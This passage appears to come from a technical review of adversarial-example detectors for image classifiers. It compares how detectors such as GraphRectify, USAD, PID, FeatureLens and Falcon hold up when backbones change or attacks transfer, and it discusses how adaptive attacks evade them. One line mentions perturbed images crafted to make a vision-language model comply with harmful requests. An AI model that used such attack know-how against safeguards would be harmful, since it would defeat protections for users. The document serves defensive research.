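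The four attacks were FGSM, 20-step PGD, a 40-step attack with a Carlini–Wagner objective, and a 100-step version of PGD with a decreasing step size. Each could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Each gave equal weight to raising the classifier's error and making the detector label the image clean.

Two further versions of the adapted detector show where the improvement comes from. One leaves out the correction, and the other keeps it but replaces the old network's nodes with zeros.

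| Change of backbone | Direct reuse | New detector | Adapted, no correction | Adapted, correction without old network | Full GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 44.4% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 31.1% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 14.1% | 78.1% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| Average | 29.9% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 87.7% |

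The full comparison has 2,700 results, of which 2,268 are separate measurements. Direct reuse needs no new data, so Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured it once for each combination and repeated the figure for all five amounts of data.

### Why direct reuse scored below chance

The reused detector scored 29.9%, which means it usually rated benign images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. An adaptive attack can produce such a score even from a detector with no signal, so the score doesn't show that the new network reversed the old signal.

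Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6 to two benign images, and the same scores to two adversarial images. Its ROC-AUC is 50%. If an adaptive attacker lowers both adversarial scores by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.5, the ROC-AUC drops to 25%. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't help, because the attacker would raise the adversarial scores instead.

A further problem with the MobileNetV2 figure is that none of the reused detector's old projections fit the new network. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 normally have the same number of channels at all four points, so the detector could keep its projections. MobileNetV2 has 24, 32, 96 and 1,280 channels there, so the experiment used random, untrained projections instead. The 14.1% therefore mostly reflects the detector's random first layer and is poor evidence about how far the two networks' features differ.

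The two changes between ResNets are a fairer test. They average 37.8%, with large differences between seeds. The change from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 gave 44.4% with a standard deviation of 13.4 points, so that result could easily be chance performance.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results tables also have no figure for the old detector on its own network under the same attacks, so the size of the drop is unknown. The best comparison is with a new detector built for the new network, which scored about 41 points higher than direct reuse after one ResNet change and 57 points higher after the other. Vashagh and Razavi-Far advise against relying on the direct-reuse figures alone and base their main claims on comparisons with new detectors and with the two reduced versions.

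### Adapting or starting afresh

The full GraphRectify system beat a new detector on average, but the result depended heavily on the dataset and the amount of data:

| Share of training images | CIFAR-10: new | CIFAR-10: adapted | STL-10: new | STL-10: adapted | SVHN: new | SVHN: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7% | 82.6% | 72.7% | 56.4% | 77.1% | 90.3% |
| 5% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 80.2% | 75.8% | 83.8% | 94.4% |
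| 10% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 82.1% | 81.9% | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| 25% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 82.4% | 86.9% | 83.4% | 94.3% |
| 100% | 88.8% | 93.2% | 84.0% | 87.0% | 82.1% | 95.4% |

Nearly all of the 3.7-point average gain comes from SVHN, where adaptation was ahead by 11.9 points. It was ahead by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and behind by about 2.7 on STL-10.

With 1% of the data, however, new detectors did better, averaging 78.9% compared with 76.4% for adapted ones. This weakens the case for the method, because an operator with very little data has the most to gain from reusing an old detector. On STL-10, new detectors also did better with 5% of the data and very slightly better with 10%.

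Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that a few examples are not enough to fit the projections and corrections, and that the new detector is simpler. But both methods train about the same number of weights, roughly 220,000 on a ResNet. The length of training may matter more. Each update used a batch of up to 128 images, and training on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 lasted only five passes through the data. One per cent of the STL-10 training set is 91 images, which fit in one batch, so the whole adaptation took five updates.

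The update counts also fit the rest of the table. New detectors did better in every setting with 40 updates or fewer, and adapted ones did better in every setting with 85 or more. SVHN training lasted 30 passes, so even 1% of its images gave about 180 updates, and adaptation did better there by 13 points. SVHN is also a different kind of task, so this doesn't prove that the number of updates made the difference, but an operator with few images could try training for longer before giving up on adaptation.

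Training also stopped after 20 batches in each pass, so the detectors with "100%" of the CIFAR-10 data were trained on at most 12,800 of the 42,000 training images. That may be why the results hardly improve beyond 25% of the data.

Adapting the old graph detector was an advantage only with guidance from the old network. Without that guidance, adapted detectors did about as well as new ones after a change between ResNets, and worse than new ones after the change to MobileNetV2.

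### Were the attacks strong enough?

GraphRectify's ROC-AUC was 83.6% against FGSM, which takes a single step, and 91.2% against the 100-step attack, even though a longer attack should evade a detector at least as well as a shorter one. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so the longer attack may have kept increasing that loss instead of optimizing to evade the detector.

The correction step may also have weakened the attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the old network's nodes as detached, so no gradient passes through them. If their attacks also treated the nodes as detached, the attacker couldn't calculate how changing the pixels would alter the guidance. GraphRectify would then look more robust than it is, and the versions without guidance wouldn't get the same advantage. An attack that uses gradients through both networks would show whether this happened.

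Even with these attacks, the adapted detector made many mistakes. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it labelled 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% for a new detector and 42.5% for the original detector reused directly.

### What carries over to the 2017 detectors

This did not test either 2017 detector. But the density detector depends on hidden features in the same way, and it has no trained projections that could adapt to new ones. A density detector fitted to the old network would still run after either swap between ResNets, because their last hidden layers normally have the same size, but it would not run after the change to MobileNetV2.

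However, the 29.9% figure can't be used to predict the density detector's performance. A trained detector can respond unpredictably to unfamiliar features, whereas the density score falls as features get farther from the references. With references from the old network, the density detector might therefore fail differently, by rejecting nearly every input, including clean ones.

We can learn even less from the results about dropout uncertainty. This detector stores no features, but it needs a network with dropout layers. Of these three networks, only MobileNetV2 normally has a dropout layer.

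### Attack images made on another network

A mismatch can also arise when the operator keeps the detector with its network but the attacker makes the images on a different one. This is common because attackers often lack access to the model they want to fool. *USAD* tested this case with detectors that judge sets of images, using the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

Older detectors of this kind use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For reference images x and incoming images y, with k as the kernel, it is

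MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The last average is similar to the 2017 density score. It measures how near the incoming features lie to the reference features, but for a whole set of images and without sorting them by class. MMD is therefore most sensitive to shifts in the features' location.

USAD instead compares natural and incoming images on two measures of variation. The first is how widely the features of a set spread, which for a Gaussian kernel is 1 − average k(x, x′). If that average is 0.6 for natural images and 0.3 for incoming ones, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The second is how much each image's features vary when the detector adds slight random noise to the image 200 times. USAD combines the differences between the two sets on both measures and flags the incoming set if the result is larger than 95% of those it gets by shuffling images between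 the sets. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

The table shows the share of 50-image adversarial sets that each detector flagged. AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks, made the images by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. WideResNets are ResNets with more channels per layer, and Swin is a transformer, a different kind of architecture.

| Network used to make the images | SAMMD (MMD) | MMDAgg (several MMD tests) | MMD-DUAL (several MMD tests) | USAD |
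|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WideResNet-28 | 38.7% | 45.9% | 93.7% | 100% |
| WideResNet-70 | 39.8% | 52.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Swin | 36.5% | 63.0% | 100% | 100% |

SAMMD lost more than half of its power when the images were made against a different network from the one whose features it used. It flagged 74.8% of the WideResNet-28 sets when it used that network's own features, so the WideResNet images weren't simply harder to detect. An attack optimised on one network evidently doesn't have to move another network's features very far. The attacks still changed the spread of those features, and a test of spread alone flagged at least 99.3% of the transferred sets under all five attacks in the experiment.

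The results were different for FGSM, a single-step attack. SAMMD flagged 61.0% of the FGSM sets made on the ResNet-18 and 76.9% of those made on the WideResNet-28. One coarse step may depend less on the details of a particular network than a series of smaller steps does.

These results are more encouraging for monitoring a stream of images than for judging single images. The transferred sets consisted entirely of adversarial images, and the attacks did not account for the detector. In a separate test with PGD images made on the ResNet-18 itself, USAD flagged only 35.0% of sets in which 40 of the 50 images were clean. Against an adaptive attack on that network, it flagged 81.8% of sets of ten images and every set of 30.

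USAD also avoids stale references, because the same network computes the features of both sets. Its results don't show that a detector would still work if moved to a new backbone.

Pang and colleagues made the only direct measurement of this kind for the 2017 density score, by moving adaptive images from a ResNet-32 to a ResNet-56. Few of their CIFAR-10 images fooled the second network. On MNIST, the ROC-AUC was above 95% for every combination of training losses, and fewer than half of the images fooled the second network. A detector does no harm by missing an image that the classifier labels correctly, so the detection rate for transferred images matters mainly for the minority that fool the classifier.

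### Other tests across networks

*Provable Adversarial Detection* tested the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in hidden layers, after training it on attacks against a ResNet-18. It caught 95.3% of PGD images made on that network but only 21% of those made on a second network, FourierNet. Feature squeezing, which compares predictions and ignores hidden features, caught 69.9% and 93%, respectively. The paper's own detector, which compares an image's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours after a secret rounding of the pixels, caught 97.2% and 99%. The paper calls these transfer attacks, which suggests that the detectors still ran on the ResNet-18 and only the network used to make the images changed.

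An older experiment seems to show an even sharper failure. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, trained detectors on BIM images from one CIFAR-10 network and tested them on images from another. The test attack was DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. These are the ROC-AUCs of the Mahalanobis detector:

| Network used for training | Tested on ResNet | Tested on ShuffleNet |
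|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 88.72% | 63.26% |
| ShuffleNet | 54.75% | 55.84% |

In the ResNet column, the score falls from 88.72% to 54.75% when the detector is trained on ShuffleNet instead of ResNet. But the detector trained on ShuffleNet did just as poorly on ShuffleNet itself, where the one trained on ResNet did better. The choice of training network and the switch from BIM to DeepFool therefore explain more of the differences in score than moving the detector between networks does. It is also unclear whether Mao and colleagues changed the network that supplied the features or only the one they attacked.

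Detectors that rely on a model's outputs seem easier to move to a different network. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) describes a detector that catches attacks on text classifiers by measuring how the logits change when words are removed. It worked on other classifiers without retraining. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, did not decline on BERT, a large language model of the time, but occasionally fell below 90% on simpler networks. The fixed order of the logits probably helps, as it did in image search.

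## Refitting the detector, or doing without the model's internals

After a model update, an operator can rebuild the 2017 detector for the new network or switch to a detector that doesn't read the network's internals. Rebuilding takes minutes for a small network, but the detector remains as vulnerable to adaptive attacks as before.

### A full refit, step by step

The order matters, because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

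1. Check that the updated network still has its dropout layers. Then record its last-hidden-layer features for every training image, sorted by true label.
2. Choose the bandwidth again by cross-validation on the new features.
3. Attack the correctly classified training images, using the updated network's gradients.
4. Make a noisy copy of each original, with a random change as large as the new attack's.
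5. Compute density and dropout uncertainty for all these images, standardise both scores with new means and standard deviations, and train the logistic regression again.
6. Set the threshold on held-out benign images, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them.

Step 5 can go wrong if a training image is included in its own density average. Feinman and colleagues describe training the regression on training images, whose features are also the reference features. In a class of 5,000, an included image's own kernel contributes 1/5,000, so its log density can't fall below about −8.5. A new image can score far lower, about −38 in the earlier example of 512 features that each differ by 0.1. The regression would then partly learn to tell stored images from new ones. The operator can avoid this by leaving each image out of its own average.

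Setting the threshold also requires held-out images, for the same reason, and enough of them to estimate the false positive rate precisely. A measured rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points with 5,000 images and about 1.5 points with 200.

### What it costs

The estimate below uses one forward pass through the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, about 41 million multiplications, as its unit. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, or about two units. The estimate assumes one attack with 50 steps and 50,000 training images, all classified correctly.

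| Step | Work | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference features | One pass per image | 50,000 |
| Bandwidth | 250 million distances within classes | 3,000 |
| Adversarial images | 50 attack steps per image | 5 million |
| Dropout uncertainty | 50 passes for each original, noisy and adversarial image | 7.5 million |
| Density scores | 5,000 distances for each of the same images | 9,000 |

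The total is about 12.6 million passes. Running the early layers only once per image cuts the dropout row to about 0.7 million and the total to 5.7 million. Training takes the equivalent of about three passes per image per epoch (one run through the training set), so the refit takes as much computation as 40 to 80 epochs of training. At a trillion multiplications per second, a modest rate for a modern graphics processor, the larger total takes about nine minutes. A Carlini–Wagner attack with 1,000 steps would add over an hour.

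For a larger model, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the nine minutes would become about two weeks, because ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and the network needs about 100 times as many multiplications per pass. But the regression learns only three numbers, so it shouldn't need an attack on every training image. With 2,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, the whole refit takes less computation than four epochs of training.

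### What a small fine-tuning might spare

Recomputing the reference features and the bandwidth takes about a third of an epoch in total, so skipping either makes little sense unless the update trains only the final weights, which leaves the features unchanged.

The new attack is the step worth skipping if possible. The operator can run the stored adversarial images through the updated network and count how many still fool it. If nearly all do, the operator can probably reuse them. If few do, as in the retraining tests of Song and colleagues, the operator has to generate new ones to refit the regression.

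A second check tests the old regression with the new reference features. The operator attacks about 500 held-out images on the updated network and measures how many the regression detects at a 5% false positive rate. A detection rate near 90% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a serious decline would be noticeable. The operator should reset the threshold whatever the result, since that requires only benign images.

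### Refits without attack images

Some newer detectors still use the network's internals but need no adversarial examples for fitting. For example, the layer-inconsistency detector from Yun and colleagues needs only benign data for both fitting and calibration. Such detectors can be refitted without generating attacks, though other steps may take more work.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attached small auxiliary networks to between 12 and 16 blocks of a frozen classifier. They trained their classifiers for 250 epochs and the auxiliary networks for up to 1,500. An operator who updated the classifier would have to retrain the auxiliary networks.

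*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) uses a second copy of the classifier, retrained on compressed images. Compression removes part of an adversarial change, so the two copies' last-layer features differ more on attacked images than on clean ones. The detector caught 97.8% to 100% of CIFAR-10 attacks. However, the threshold was chosen to let every clean image pass, apparently using the same test images, so the false positive rate on new images is unknown. After an update to the classifier, the operator would have to retrain the second copy and rebuild the stored class profiles for both networks.

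### A small network that measures energy

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, built a detector that does not depend on the protected model. It is a separate network that takes only the image as input, with three convolutional layers and about 5,900 weights. Its score, called the energy, is the average absolute value of the last layer's outputs.

The detector is trained one layer at a time, and each layer is frozen before the next one starts. Training pushes the energy of natural images towards 0.1 and that of adversarial images towards 0.9, 1.3 and 2.3 in successive layers. The adversarial images come from a PGD attack on a surrogate network, which the operator trains on the same data as the protected network but with a different architecture. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the energies of 200 natural images.

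The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a VGG19, another convolutional network, as the protected model. The Square attack queries the classifier while altering random squares of the image, and the FAB attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

| Attack | Made on a MobileNet-v2 | Made on the protected VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98% | 98% |
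| PGD, up to 4/255 | 97% | 97% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 79% | 79% |
| Square | 79% | 80% |
| AutoAttack | 79% | 80% |
| FAB | 50% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 98% |

The attacker's choice of network made almost no difference. Results for most attacks also stayed within a few points when Moitra and colleagues changed the surrogate.

The paper calls these figures ROC-AUCs, but they change with the threshold, which a ROC-AUC can't do. They look like the average of two rates at one threshold, the share of attacks caught and the share of natural images passed. With 5% false alarms, that average can't exceed 97.5%, which rounds to the 98% in the table, and 79% would mean the detector caught only about 63% of attacks. The paper also reports that 39% of the Carlini–Wagner images made on the VGG19 both fooled it and passed the detector, which fits this reading.

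The 2017 tests counted Gaussian noise as benign, but Moitra and colleagues count it as an attack. Their noise raised the classifier's error rate from 41% to 77%, so rejecting the noisy images was often right. But the detector evidently responds to added noise in general, and would probably reject many grainy photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

They tried no adaptive attack. Their "white-box" attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. An attacker with access to the detector could add the detector's energy to the attack's objective.

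### Fifty-one numbers from the image

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, replace the learned detector network with fixed measurements:

- nine describe how the image's energy is spread over fine and coarse detail;
- 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes;
- two describe edges and texture;
- one measures the distance from a set of normal images.

A small classifier uses these 51 numbers to label an image as adversarial or normal. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a small neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images for each type of attack.

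When training and test images came from the same attack, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. It fell when the attacks differed, to a low of 86.17% for the neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial ImageNet images. The ROC-AUC in that test was still 99.19%, so the scores separated adversarial from benign images almost perfectly, and the errors came from a poorly placed threshold. An operator might recover much of the lost accuracy by resetting the threshold on current benign images.

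The paper's proof that adversarial and clean images are linearly separable covers only one pair of images at a time. A straight boundary can separate any two distinct points, but that doesn't imply that a single boundary separates all adversarial images from all clean ones.

FeatureLens is model-independent by design, but the experiments don't test this directly. Yang and colleagues don't name the networks that their FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner images were made to fool, and they report no comparison between protected models. The closest test used images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy was 86.82% for changes of up to 16/255 and 98.20% with no limit on the change. Yang and colleagues also tried no adaptive attack. An attacker can't get a useful gradient from the decision trees, but could train the neural-network version on the same measurements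 and attack that.

### Are adversarial changes high-frequency?

FeatureLens relies heavily on frequency, and other detectors use only frequency. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (2024) breaks each image into frequency components, counts how many fall into each of five ranges of values, and feeds the counts to a decision tree. It reports 100% detection accuracy on every model and dataset tested. Attacks on pixels flattened a sharp peak in the distribution of component values. Ordinary camera noise would probably flatten it too, so the result is weak evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms on noisy images.

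Adversarial changes can also be low-frequency. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reviews contradictory findings on this. Some researchers found networks most vulnerable to changes in fine detail, while others built successful attacks from low frequencies alone, even against defended models. One group concluded that which frequencies matter depends only on the dataset. A detector that looks for fine-grained noise may therefore fail when an attacker uses only coarse changes.

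### What an image-only detector can't know

A model update doesn't change the score an image-only detector gives an image, so the detector's false positive rate on the same traffic stays the same. Its detection rate may change, because attackers will make new images for the new model, and these may look different from the ones the detector was trained on.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much detection worsens when a detector is trained on attacks against a different network from the one it protects. They tested EPS-AD, which scores images with a pretrained image-generating model, on attacks against a ResNet-50. Its average ROC-AUC was 87.49% when its training attacks targeted that network and 85.80% when they targeted a ResNet-101. For SID, which pairs the classifier with a second one,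 the average fell from 87.58% to 82.12% when the training attacks targeted a VGG16 instead of the VGG19 under test. The networks in each pair were similar, so detection could worsen more with a very different architecture.

An image-only detector also can't tell whether an altered image fools the current model, so it would keep rejecting old attack images that the updated network labels correctly. And a tiny change aimed exactly at the model's decision boundary may leave no visible trace in the image, as the FAB result shows.

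### Asking a second model

A compromise is to use the protected model's outputs but not its features. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) already described measuring disagreement among several models, since one adversarial example may not fool them all. Han and colleagues turned this into a detector called PID. Its score is 1 minus the probability that an auxiliary model assigns to the protected model's predicted label. If the protected model predicts "cat" and the auxiliary model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If the auxiliary model gives "cat" only 0.04, the score is 0.96.

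The auxiliary model has to differ from the protected one. An ordinary ResNet-34 often made the same mistakes as a VGG19, because attacks transfer between convolutional networks, so Han and colleagues chose a large vision transformer. They tested it with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each protected network. The standard column averages ten attack settings, and the other two columns use changes of up to 8/255.

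| Protected model | Standard attacks | PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary VGG19 | 99.29% | 98.54% | 58.13% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained VGG19 | 99.30% | 99.68% | 87.19% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.31% | 98.54% | 79.28% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 96.81% | 96.17% | 86.00% |

The first two rows are good evidence that a detector can keep working when the protected model's weights change. The auxiliary model stayed the same while the protected model's training changed completely, and the average ROC-AUC moved by 0.01 points.

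The adaptive attack pushes both models towards the same wrong label. It reduced PID's detection almost to chance against the ordinary VGG19. Adversarial training helped, mainly because it made the classifier harder to fool.

The tests also leave out images that the protected model got wrong before any attack. The adversarially trained VGG19 misclassifies about 26% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the transformer only 1.65%, so PID would flag most of the VGG19's mistakes. Flagging them may be welcome, but PID would reject far more images than one would expect from the table. An operator who can replace the protected model could simply use the transformer as the classifier, so PID makes most sense where the model can't be replaced.

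*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of models built for different tasks. The ROC-AUC was above 85% for every pair of models and above 95% for most. Similar backbones worked best, because an attack on one model then also disturbed the other's output and made the two inconsistent. Han and colleagues found the opposite. Replacing one backbone in such a pair is likely to change how well it detects attacks.

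### Adding noise and asking again

*Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents Falcon, a detector for commercial services that return only labels and confidence scores. Falcon queries the protected model twice, once with the image and once with a noisy copy. Adversarial images usually lie near a decision boundary, so the added noise changes the model's output more for them than for clean images.

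Falcon tailors the noise to each image. One network compresses and reconstructs the image, and the difference between the original and the reconstruction, mostly fine detail, becomes the noise pattern. A second network sets the noise's strength. Both networks learn from clean images alone, without access to the protected model. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's confidences before and after the noise is added, plus 1 if the predicted label changes. For example, the score is about 0.01 if the confidences move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), and about 1.51 if they move to (0.3, 0.7).

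Falcon provides the clearest evidence of a detector working across architectures. Trained on images from only ten ImageNet classes, it detected 80.5% to 84.7% of attacks on a 1,000-class ResNet-50 and 81.6% to 86.3% on a DenseNet-169, at a 5% false positive rate. It detected 78% to 96% of attacks on six commercial services, although each test used only 100 images. Feature squeezing detected at most 28% of attacks on either ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169.

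Shen, Bi and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. On the 1,000-class ResNet-50, the strongest one lowered the detection rate from about 82% to 52%. In another test, raising the attacker's perturbation limit from 8/255 to 75/255 lowered Falcon's ROC-AUC only from 91.4% to 87.5%. The larger limit should make evasion far easier, so the attacks' search for adversarial examples was probably too weak, and the true detection rate under adaptive attack may be well below 52%.
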